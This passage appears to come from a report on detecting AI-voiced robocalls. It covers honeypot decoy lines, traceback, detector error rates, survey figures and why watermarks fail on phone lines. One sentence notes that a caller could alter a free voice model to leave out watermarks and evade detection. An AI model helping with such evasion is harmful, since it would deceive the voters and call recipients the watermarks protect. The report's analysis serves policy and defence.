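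Human suspicion is even less informative when AI calls are rare. In the best combination of rates from the scam experiment, people recognized 70.3% of AI callers but also mistook 54.2% of human callers for AI. At those rates, if about 1% of callers were AI, only 1.3% of the callers people took for AI would really be AI, compared with about 1% of callers picked at random.

A correct alert also doesn't show that the call is unlawful. The voter may have consented to it, or the caller may be unable to speak without a synthesiser. A phone company that blocked every call that triggered an alert would block these calls too.

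Detectors are more useful when someone already has a reason to suspect a call. If a candidate denies recording a message, the chance that the voice is synthetic is much higher than 1%, so an alert is more likely to be correct. Investigators can also examine a clean copy of the recording if they find one on an answering machine or at the company that placed the calls.

### Complaints and decoy lines

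Regulators mostly look for illegal calls, whatever kind of voice they use, and many cases begin with complaints. Altwlkany and colleagues, citing Federal Trade Commission figures, report that Americans sent the Do Not Call Registry more than 2.6 million complaints in 2025, 61.2% of them about robocalls. These complaints help identify the numbers and messages causing trouble, but they don't reliably show which calls use AI voices, because people often can't recognise them.

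Researchers and companies also run honeypots, which are decoy phone numbers that nobody uses. Anyone who calls one repeatedly is probably dialling numbers in bulk. Altwlkany and colleagues ran more than 100,000 honeypots between June 2025 and February 2026, with two breaks, and logged over 9 million calls. For part of that time, the system rejected every call and recorded only the numbers and the time. For the rest, it answered, warned callers that it was recording and gave them five seconds to hang up.

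The number of calls sometimes fell to a tenth of its earlier level after the system began answering. The researchers suspect that the callers' software recognised an answering machine and stopped calling. Only about a quarter of the US recordings contained any speech. An AI agent that waits for a live person before speaking would also leave no voice to analyse.

Decoy lines can still reveal which calls come from the same operation. The researchers grouped numbers that had called the same decoy within 24 hours, then compared what the callers said. Messages within a group were much more alike than messages from different groups. This method can find a calling operation even if it keeps changing the number it displays, and it works for human, recorded and AI voices.

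Political calls may be harder to catch with decoy numbers. No registered voter owns these numbers, so a campaign that dials from a voter list will probably reach few of them, while a scammer who dials at random will reach more.

Traceback can then lead investigators to the caller. In New Hampshire, investigators identified the company that placed the fake Biden calls within 16 days, but by then the primary was two weeks past. The effect of such efforts on the overall number of robocalls is also unclear. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024) found that robocalls had fallen by between 25% and 50%, but could not attribute the decline to any single factor. The remaining robocallers had adapted to STIR/SHAKEN.

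Traceback identifies who carried the call, but not how the voice was made. In New Hampshire, the magician who made the recording provided that information. In other cases, investigators could ask the company that supplied the voice agent for its prompts, logs and invoices, which would usually be better evidence than a detector's score.

For some offences, regulators don't need to know whether the voice was synthetic. An unsolicited recorded call to a US cellphone needs consent whether a person or software spoke the words. The distinction matters more in live conversations, because a caller could claim that a volunteer was talking. It also matters under Louisiana's Act 559, which applies only if the caller used AI.

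### How many robocalls use AI voices

No regulator appears to publish a count of robocalls with AI voices, and Altwlkany and colleagues did not sort their recordings into synthetic and human voices. The best available measurement comes from Hiya, a company that sells call protection. From 10 January to 20 March 2025, it ran recordings from its US decoy lines through its own detector, which found AI-generated audio in 25% of the 8,455 calls with enough speech to analyse.

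Hiya doesn't give the detector's error rates, and the true share of calls containing AI audio depends heavily on them. If the detector caught 90% of AI calls and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 23.5%. If it did no better than the simple detector that Sukhdeve and colleagues tested on compressed speech, which missed 23.5% of AI speech and wrongly flagged 23.5% of human speech, the true share would be under 3%. A commercial detector is probably better than that.

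Even if the 25% is accurate, it applies only to calls to decoy lines that contained enough speech, not to all phone calls. Hiya classified 55% of a subset of the AI calls as fraud and 35% as a nuisance. It did not report how many were political, or how many were conversations rather than recordings. The company sells an app that warns people about AI voices, so it benefits from a high figure.

OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), a summary in a monitor of AI incidents, gives a similar figure for something quite different, the share of people who received a deepfake voice scam call within a year. The figure seems to come from a survey. Respondents can report only the AI calls they noticed, and they may include calls from humans who sounded odd.

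Surveys are better at measuring trust. In a Hiya survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries, 34% said scams had reduced their trust in phone calls over the past year, according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread*. American respondents received about ten unwanted calls a week. Lower trust and frequent unwanted calls may make more people ignore unknown numbers, which would hurt honest campaigns whether their callers are human or AI.

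### Watermarks on a phone call

The company that generates a voice can hide a faint pattern, called a watermark, in the sound, and a matching program can later look for it. Finding the pattern can be much stronger evidence that the voice is synthetic than a general impression that it sounds synthetic.

A watermark has to survive the phone line, which removes high and low frequencies and compresses what remains. Someone also has to check for it during the call. A phone company or a phone's own software could do this, but would need to recognise the watermarks of many voice companies. Bhatti and colleagues note that such methods typically depend on being built into the wider system. A voter who answers an ordinary phone cannot use them.

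Labels stored in a file are even less useful for calls. They may identify the program that made a recording, but an ordinary call transmits only the sound. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to supply such information for the images they generate and to offer free tools for detecting synthetic media. A voter would need a recording of a call to use such a tool on it.

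Ahmed reports that in Brennan Center tests between February and August 2026, most general chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. The chatbots still failed with images after the California law took effect.

A missing watermark doesn't prove that the speaker is human. The voice may come from a company that doesn't use watermarks, or the caller may have altered a freely available model to leave them out. Watermarks therefore work best when callers aren't trying to hide their use of AI.

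Phone companies could instead mark calls from verified human callers, but this might not help people judge the voice. When Erscoi and Kinnunen attached the words "This originates from a verified source" to randomly chosen clips, listeners' ability to detect synthetic speech did not clearly change. A faulty mark could also do harm. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites findings from the US standards agency NIST that people distrust authentic material more when its label is incomplete or falsified than when it has no label. A volunteer whose mark got lost between two phone companies might therefore find it harder to win a voter's trust than before the system existed.
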